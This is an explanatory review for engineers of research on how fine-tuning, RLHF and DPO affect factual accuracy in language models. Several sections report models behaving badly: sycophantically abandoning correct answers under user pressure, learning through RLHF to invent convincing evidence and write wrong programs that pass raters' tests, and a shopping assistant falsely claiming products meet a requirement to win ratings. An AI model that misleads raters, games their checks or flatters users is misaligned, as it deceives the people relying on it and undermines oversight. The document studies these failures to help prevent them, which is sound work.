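L_distill = average over all tokens of τ² × KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token and q is the student's. The KL divergence between them is the sum of p(v) × ln[p(v)/q(v)] over every possible token v, and it is zero when the two sets are the same. Suppose the teacher gives "Italy" a probability of 90% and "Greece" 10%. If the student moves to 50% for each, the divergence is 0.37. If it moves to 10% for "Italy" and 90% for "Greece", the divergence is 1.76.

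The weight λ sets how much the drift counts. The temperature τ divides the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities, so a value below 1 emphasises the most probable tokens. The factor τ² offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the term.

Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5. They created the teacher by training the model on known facts for one pass, so it had learned the format but none of the new facts. A teacher frozen before any training hindered the student from learning the format, and one frozen later had already started to forget. A larger λ protected the old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

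The student can learn a fact to which the teacher assigns a low probability. If λ and τ are both 1 and the answer is a single token, the loss is lowest when the student gives the new answer a probability of (1 + p)/2, where p is the teacher's probability for it. If p is 2%, the student's probability is 51%, which makes the new answer the most probable one. The other answers share the remaining 49% in the same proportions as in the teacher.

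With τ at 0.5, the same reasoning gives a probability between a half and about two-thirds. Software that samples its answers from such a model could therefore often return something other than the new fact, so an engineer should use greedy answers instead.

Self-distillation also helped in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the held-out facts was 11 to 12 points lower after standard SFT than after training on known facts alone, and 2 to 3 points lower after self-distillation.

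The evidence from more realistic training data is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts was 79.5% after standard SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so this is a difference of 13 questions, and standard SFT ended six below the original model.

### Why one fact damages another

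The forgetting has three rival explanations. The first is that rewarding a model for answering questions beyond its stored knowledge may teach it to answer without using that knowledge. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is that similar facts interfere with each other. If a model represents two places in similar ways internally, changing what it recalls about one will also affect what it recalls about the other.

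Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both sets, and the researchers measured how much it forgot about real places.

With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the name-like names but only about 4 points for the random identifiers. If the main cause were the habit of answering unfamiliar questions, both sets should have done similar damage. They should also have done so if the cause were limited capacity, since each set contained a million facts. Replacing the real countries used as answers with made-up names or random labels left the results almost unchanged.

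The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like string with random ones and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. They measured how similar the names were to those of real cities by the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on real places |
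|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more the new names resembled real ones, the more the model forgot. The paper explains this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a key (its internal representation) that retrieves an answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. If enough of these small changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". The chance of forgetting a fact is roughly

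g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function, m is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. A fact is therefore safer if the model was more confident about it to begin with. This fits the results for MaybeKnown facts, on which standard SFT lowered accuracy from about 64% to 43%, a larger fall than for HighlyKnown ones.

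The formula puts the four kinds of name in the right order, but its predictions are wrong when the measured similarities are used directly. With those values, S is about 40 times as large for a million random identifiers as for 10,000 name-like names, so the identifiers should cause more forgetting, but they caused less than half as much. Cosine similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, because the representations of unrelated texts also have a lot in common.

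This experiment does not rule out the answering habit as a cause of other hallucinations. It tested only facts the model already knew, so it could not show whether the model became more likely to guess when it did not know the answer. The finance models invented amounts of money to fill a gap in the text, not because they had forgotten something. A learned habit of answering explains that better than interference does.

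### Where the damage occurs

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks this learning in a very small model, with 44 million parameters, trained from scratch on invented biographies. The model first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common. Its progress then stalled before it began to learn facts about individuals. As soon as it did, it also started to make confident false predictions about people it had never seen, though with less confidence than for people in its training data.

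When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies partly restored it. This seems to contradict the advice to stop early, since most of the damage came first. But the early collapse may be specific to very small models or to this training set-up, because PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly after Gekhman and colleagues briefly trained it on only Unknown facts.

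The studies also disagree about which part of the network is responsible. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the forgetting in a tiny network with no attention layers. They conclude that new facts corrupt the memories in the feed-forward layers. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on new facts reduced the model's attention to the person named in the question. When they penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, the model forgot less.

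The two findings are compatible if damage to one part of the network affects the other. An attention layer's output depends on the feed-forward layers below it, so the penalty may have protected those feed-forward layers as well.

### Question types with only new facts

The experiments by Dang and colleagues are most useful for deciding what to put in a training set. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half.

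Training on new facts mostly reduced accuracy on the type of question that contained them. When the researchers replaced all the birth-year training questions with questions about people new to the model, its accuracy on the test group's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Its accuracy on death years, where the training questions were still about familiar people, fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

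A few new facts of one type did little harm when the training set also contained known facts of that type. When the researchers removed those known facts, even a few new ones caused severe forgetting. The overall share of new facts in a training set can therefore be misleading. A set in which 95% of the facts are known could still be harmful if the other 5% are the only facts about, say, bolt spacing.

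Accuracy on the affected question type fell more in the larger models, although they had a different training schedule. The average drop, relative to original accuracy, was 54% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B. When the smallest model was trained on real facts instead of invented ones, the drop was 37%.

Continued pretraining caused the same problem when it went on long enough. With ten times the usual data, accuracy on birth years was 81.7% when all the material was familiar and 13.0% when the birth years were new. The training text was questions and answers joined together, so ordinary documents might have a different effect.

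As a remedy, Dang and colleagues also tried training the model only on new facts, then on known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known material. Mixing the same data in random order worked less well. The tests covered only old facts, so they do not show how many new facts the model retained.

### Clause numbers, part numbers and editions

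Engineering documents contain many near-identical names, such as clauses 6.3.2 and 6.3.3 or two part numbers that differ in one digit. No published experiment appears to have tested whether these interfere with each other, so any answer must be inferred from the results on places and people.

The experiment with random identifiers, which look like clause numbers, found little damage to what the model knew about real cities. Random identifiers don't resemble real cities, but new clause numbers resemble those a model already knows. Training on a new standard might therefore leave the model's general knowledge intact but damage what it knows about other standards.

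More encouragingly, the model in that experiment learned a million random identifiers of the same form and gave the right country for each. So a model can keep very similar names apart, at least when it trains on all of them together. The risk of confusing them is probably greater if a firm trains its model on one standard this year and another the next.

Different editions of the same standard may be the hardest case. A question about the 2012 edition can differ from one about the 2022 edition by a single number, even when the answers are different. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts reduces accuracy mainly on questions worded like those in the training data. After they trained a model on one reasoning task with new facts, its accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

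Training on the 2022 edition might therefore overwrite values from the 2012 edition. A firm that designs only to the current edition might welcome that, but a firm that maintains equipment built to the old edition would not.

Training a model on some facts can also improve its knowledge of related ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts, and 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts, which were not in the training data, moved to a higher category. Their retest suggests that up to about 20% might have moved by chance, so the real benefit is smaller. They point out that facts in a specialist field are more closely connected than those in their test, which could make the effect stronger in engineering.

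All of these studies used short factual questions, mostly encyclopedic ones, with answers of a few words. A clause in a standard often has conditions and exceptions, and applying it may require a calculation. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest open model had 32 billion, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

### Choosing a training method

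The best method depends mainly on whether the model has to learn new facts or only a way of working, such as a firm's report format.

| Method | Does the model learn the new facts? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out Unknown facts | No | Sorting takes many answers per question |
| Replace their answers with "I don't know" | No | The model also abstains on some questions it could answer |
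| Stop training early | Only a few | The best stopping point differs between tasks |
| Mix in known facts | Yes | It prevents only part of the forgetting |
| Train attention layers only | Almost none | It needs tighter restrictions in larger models |
| Self-distillation | Yes | A second copy of the model has to run during training |

If the model only has to learn a format, filtering is the most direct choice. The training set should keep the MaybeKnown facts, because training on HighlyKnown facts alone can suppress weaker knowledge. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, training this way lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%. Early stopping takes less work because the developer does not have to sort the whole training set, but they still need test questions to decide when to stop.

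If the model has to learn the contents of a standard, self-distillation has the best evidence. It would make sense to combine it with examples of every question type that the model already answers correctly. For instance, a set of questions about new bolt spacings would include some spacings the model already knows. Nobody has tested this combination on a standard. Kaplan and colleagues treated LoRA and self-distillation as alternatives, so a team that needs LoRA to save memory would have to test how well the two work together.

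More elaborate training schedules have added little so far. After training on MaybeKnown facts, Li and colleagues sorted all the facts again and trained on those that had become MaybeKnown, along with a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones. This raised the test accuracy of Qwen2-7B from 33.0% to 33.8%.

A developer can detect forgetting during training with a few hundred held-out questions from the same field, whichever method they choose. The questions should cover MaybeKnown facts as well as HighlyKnown ones. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, standard SFT lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown facts but by 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown ones, so testing only HighlyKnown facts would have missed the larger drop.

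## What human ratings reward when the rater cannot check the engineering

RLHF relies on human raters to steer a model away from false answers. If raters cannot tell that a yield strength or a clause number is wrong, they judge the answer on other qualities, such as how clear and confident it sounds, and training reinforces those qualities instead.

### From paired answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the RLHF procedure that many later developers adapted. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT.

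They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the model then wrote between four and nine answers, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers used the pairs to train the reward model, which gives each answer a single score, r. They fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

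P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. Training lowers the average loss over the rated pairs, where the loss is −ln P and P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1 point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does. The best-fitting lead depends only on how often raters prefer an answer, whatever their reasons. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, that lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

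In the last stage, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts without human ratings, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it tries to raise is

reward = r − β × ln(p_new/p_old)

where p_old is the probability that the SFT model gave to the answer and p_new is its current probability. The second term penalises drift from the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as probable loses 2.3β points. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. DPO assumes the same preference formula and a similar penalty.

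Neither formula has a term for truth, so whether training favours true answers depends largely on the raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected mainly for their ability to recognise harmful output and their sensitivity to different groups' preferences. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

### A comparison with an error that few raters notice

Suppose raters compare two answers to the beam question from earlier. One uses the correct second moment of area, finds that the beam sags too much, and advises the engineer to confirm the value in a table. The other uses the wrong value and states without any caveat that the beam passes.

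All the numbers in this example are invented. Raters who notice the error prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. Those who miss it prefer the correct answer only 30% of the time, because the wrong one sounds surer. If raters notice a share d of the errors, the correct answer wins this share of comparisons:

0.9d + 0.3(1 − d) = 0.3 + 0.6d

When the detection rate d is 30%, the correct answer wins 48% of comparisons, so training favours the error. It would win half of them if d were one third.

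Training can turn this narrow majority into a large one. The best-fitting lead for the correct answer is ln(0.48/0.52), or −0.08 points. Tuning that fully maximised the penalised reward would multiply the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the other's by e^(lead/β). The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model gave each answer half the time before tuning.

| Errors that raters notice | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Correct answers after tuning |
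|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 48% | 31% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 54% | 83% |
| 60% | 66% | 99.9% |

The changes would be less extreme in practice, because real training usually stops earlier and a real reward model generalizes across many questions. The break-even point also depends on how persuasive the error is. If raters who miss the error prefer the correct answer 45% of the time instead of 30%, the break-even point falls to 11% of errors noticed.

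Raters notice some kinds of error more often than others. For example, they might notice 80% of unit errors but only 10% of wrong section properties. Training on their ratings would then reduce unit errors and encourage wrong section properties. The overall hallucination rate could fall while the remaining errors became harder to find.

### Gains in InstructGPT and GPT-4

The best early evidence for RLHF comes from tasks whose answers raters could check. Ouyang and colleagues tested models on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Raters marked 41% of GPT-3's outputs as hallucinated and 21% of InstructGPT's.

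However, RLHF may not have caused that fall. OpenAI's announcement of the same models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The whole improvement came from SFT, and the rate then more than doubled during RLHF. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training and asked raters to put truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also observed that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often leads to more false facts.

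InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" when uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Preference tuning can therefore make a model better at following an instruction to abstain.

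OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a larger gain on TruthfulQA, most of which came after RLHF. The base GPT-4 model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained the test questions. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but the two models had different pretraining, so this difference does not isolate the effect of RLHF. On multiple-choice exams, the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average, which suggests that RLHF added little knowledge.

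The tuning also damaged calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched how often it was right, but the tuned model's confidence was a much worse match. An engineer who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right needs its confidence to be accurate. Human raters are not the only possible cause of overconfidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with automatic rewards for factuality and calibration still gave most of its claims a confidence close to 1 during training.

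Newer models are more accurate, but their published scores rarely separate the effects of each training stage. For example, the large fall in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra reflects the combined effect of every change OpenAI made between them.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Raters may also reward sycophancy, where a model gives answers that match what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After each answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy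 fell by as much as 27%, in Llama 2.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. When the user is wrong, the raters' preference for agreement therefore conflicts with their preference for truth.

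Sharma and colleagues then used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is higher than it would be with ordinary answers, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, while the bare corrections were short.

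Crowd-workers without internet access compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so an engineer who believes the wrong value may be a worse judge.

It is less clear how much of the sycophancy comes from preference tuning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and only some forms increased during it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Base models largely did not give up an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training showed this behavior. Some of those versions were saved after SFT, so preference tuning is probably not the only cause.

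Yao and colleagues also found that when the user's objection named an alternative, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. A model might therefore strongly favor the correct deflection limit and still abandon it when an engineer misremembers the clause and proposes a different limit.

Developers have tried to correct sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document that covers the withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and a training reward aimed at sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that sycophancy research does not measure how people perceive the answers. That objection matters less in engineering, where changing a correct value under pressure is an error whether or not anyone perceives it as flattery.

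### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A model may also become better at persuading raters without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real people in two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote a program to solve a problem.

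For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to human judgements of the same kind of task, and another with ratings from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they simulated them with a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable substitute because student raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

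Humans judged the finished models in every case. One group was 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. The other was ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run the programs and write tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
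|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from ChatbotArena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of the same kind of task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, while the share of correct answers hardly rose. In the second row, they misjudged more than half of the answers. When the model had been trained on ChatbotArena ratings, they rejected only 29.8% of its wrong answers. If rejecting an answer means noticing the error, that rate is just below the one-third break-even point in the beam example. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the tuned model and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain the result.

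The tuned reading model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case it invented a quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test.

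Engineers often check calculations the same way, by trying a simple load case or looking for a familiar mistake. A model trained on such checks could learn to pass them and still be wrong elsewhere. The rewards were the main cause of the problem in this experiment. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

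Both models were small by current standards, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in today's leading models. Raters also had only a few minutes per answer. More time would probably help, but developers who need tens of thousands of comparisons have a strong reason to keep each one short.

### A false claim about screen resolution

People often rate an answer before they know whether the advice worked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. The customer asked about a requirement, decided whether to buy, and rated the conversation.

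Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers in the training data. It made 10,000 comparisons between conversations, which the researchers used to train assistants based on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three products had it, but none did. This was a faithfulness error, because the correct resolutions were in the assistant's input.

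The researchers scored each outcome by its actual value to the customer. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. Satisfaction ratings were also on a scale from −1 to 1. With PPO, the Llama 2 assistant earned an average rating of 0.97, but its average value to the customer was −0.71. Only buying an unsuitable product scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. DPO produced the same pattern, with a rating of 0.95 and a value of −0.51.

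Liang and colleagues then delayed the customer's rating of the conversation. A language model first simulated what happened after the purchase, so the simulated customer learned whether the product met the requirement. With PPO, the average rating fell to 0.41 but the value to the customer rose to 0.18. The method works because a persuasive claim can change a customer's expectations but not what the product does.

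A separate experiment with 200 real people tested two Llama 3 assistants after training with DPO.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

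Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Tuning on immediate ratings also harmed accuracy on other subjects. Llama 3 8B was tuned only on shopping, but its question-answering accuracy on HaluEval, a benchmark in which models have to recognise hallucinated text, fell from 57% to 50%. With delayed ratings, its accuracy was 58%.

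Delayed feedback suits some engineering questions. If a model misstates a pump's rated head, a commissioning test can reveal the error within weeks. But a slab with too little reinforcement may stand for decades before anyone finds the error, and a generous safety margin can hide a wrong value permanently. Simulating the outcome would avoid the wait, but it requires correct data. Liang and colleagues had such data in a complete table of product features. A language model that simulates a beam using the same wrong section property it gave in its answer would report that the beam performed well.

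### Helping raters notice more errors

Engineers should notice more technical errors than crowd-workers, but none of these experiments recruited practising engineers as raters. The closest were the ten students in the programming task, who still accepted almost half of the tuned model's wrong programs. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to test GPT-4, and used some of their data in training. But it asked them to find dangerous behaviour rather than judge thousands of routine technical answers.

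Even experts need reference material to check values that nobody remembers, such as the section properties in the beam example. Earlier results suggest that such material makes judgements more consistent. The graders of PS-HalluBench, who had reference answers, agreed with each other far more often than the engineering judges in SciFactCheck, who had web search results. The tasks differed, so better references may explain only part of the gap.

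A checklist helps if it directs raters to errors they would otherwise miss. For the beam, it should tell them to look up every recalled value. Their checklist answers also have to affect the reward. InstructGPT's raters could mark an answer as hallucinated, but the reward model learned only from their rankings. When OpenAI trained GPT-4 on when to refuse requests, another copy of GPT-4 classified each answer using a written list of rules, and the classification contributed to the reward.

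Developers can also make the wrong answer less persuasive. If both answers appear in the same format and tone, raters who miss the error might choose the correct one 50% of the time instead of 30%. The break-even detection rate would then be zero, and every error raters noticed would move training toward correct answers. But the model would no longer learn from the ratings when to sound uncertain.

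Adding more raters may not help if they only vote. With the invented numbers from the beam example, each rater chooses the correct answer 48% of the time, and a majority of five independent raters would choose it only 46% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five notices the error is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If that rater can show the others the right row of the section table, and they then judge as if they had noticed the error themselves, they choose the correct answer in 80% of comparisons.

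## Preference tuning with answers labelled for truth

A developer who does not trust raters to notice a wrong value can check the answers and label the true one as better, regardless of which one raters prefer. The training method stays the same.

### The DPO loss

Much of this work uses DPO. Each training pair has a chosen answer C and a rejected answer R to the same question. The loss for one pair is

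loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_new(C)/p_old(C)) − ln(p_new(R)/p_old(R))])

p_old and p_new are an answer's probabilities under the starting model and the model in training, as in the RLHF penalty. Each logarithm is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less probable. With a larger β, a smaller change in these probabilities lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

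Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training brings the log-ratios to +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. The bracket is 2 − (−1) = 3, so σ(0.1 × 3) is 0.574 and the loss falls to 0.554.

Like the RLHF formulas, this one has no term for truth, so swapping the labels would train the model to prefer the false answer.

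The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same 0.554, although both answers have become less probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports this problem in a test that paired true answers with the false ones that were most probable under the model. DPO alone lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a factual benchmark with many obscure subjects, from 13.1% to 9.7%. Liu, Lv and colleagues explain that when the true answer starts with a very low probability, DPO lowers the probability of the false answer instead of raising that of the true one.

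Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer to DPO raised accuracy to 37.7%, against 30.0% for next-token training alone. DPO alone did help on another set of facts, raising accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%, but it is still an unreliable way to teach a model the values in a new standard.

### Early sources of truth labels

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) proposed two ways to label pairs of answers without human raters in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Both give each claim in an answer a truthfulness score and prefer the answer with the higher average. One method scores claims by checking them against a reference text. The other uses the model's own confidence, which needs no reference text but cannot correct a mistake the model is sure of. If a superseded load factor appears in thousands of old textbooks, the model will probably be confident in it, and this training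 would reinforce it.

*FLAME* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, checked answers against reference texts. A model wrote ten biographies of each person, and FActScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia, scored them. From each of the 45 possible pairs, the researchers chose the biography with the higher score, discarding ties.

### F-DPO

Preference data is plentiful, but the chosen answer is sometimes false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces F-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects such data. F-DPO labels every answer as factual or hallucinated, then swaps the chosen and rejected answers if only the rejected one is factual.

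F-DPO also subtracts a margin λ from the bracket in the loss whenever the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not. The researchers recommend a λ of 100. In the worked example, the bracket then falls from 3 to −97, and the loss is 9.7 instead of 0.554. The push on a pair is proportional to 1 − σ, which rises here from 0.43 to almost 1, so the margin makes the push a little more than twice as strong. It also keeps the push from weakening until the bracket, before the margin is subtracted, gets close to 100.

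The training set had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the chosen answer was factual and the rejected one was hallucinated. In each of the other 25,000, both answers were factual or both were hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. To get enough false answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the results, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality without a reference answer. Answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations, and the table gives these as a share of all answers.

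| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, while F-DPO lowered it in every model except Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with corrected labels alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

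These figures probably overstate the gain in truthfulness. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that it scores highly. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they depended on whether an answer was appropriate as well as whether it was true. In one published example, it gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that agreed to help bypass an agency's encryption, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal actions, and 9 to an answer that declined. A model that merely refused more harmful requests would therefore appear to hallucinate less.

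The improvement also shrank on unfamiliar prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO, and its helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10. The other six models were as helpful as before or slightly more so. TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on these questions from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

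### Long answers that gain accuracy by saying less

A model that writes several paragraphs can become more accurate by leaving things out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long factual answers. They scored answers by precision, the share of claims that VeriScore could support from a web search.

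For DPO, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and picked the pair with the largest difference in precision. The more precise answer tends to be shorter because it has fewer false statements, so DPO can teach the model to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by 10% or less.

They also trained a version with GRPO, using a reward with up to three parts:

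reward = F/(T + 1) + a × ln(1 + F) + b × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and relevance count.

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are supported. On precision alone, the short answer scores higher, with 10/11 = 0.91 against 40/51 = 0.78. If a is 0.1, the detail term adds 0.24 to the short answer's score and 0.37 to the long answer's. The totals are then 1.15 and 1.16, so the long answer scores slightly higher despite its 10 unsupported claims.

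Rewarding detail also lets a model score well by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term prevents this, because a judge should prefer an answer about the person.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
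|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT and GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT and GRPO, precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT and GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT and GRPO, all three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

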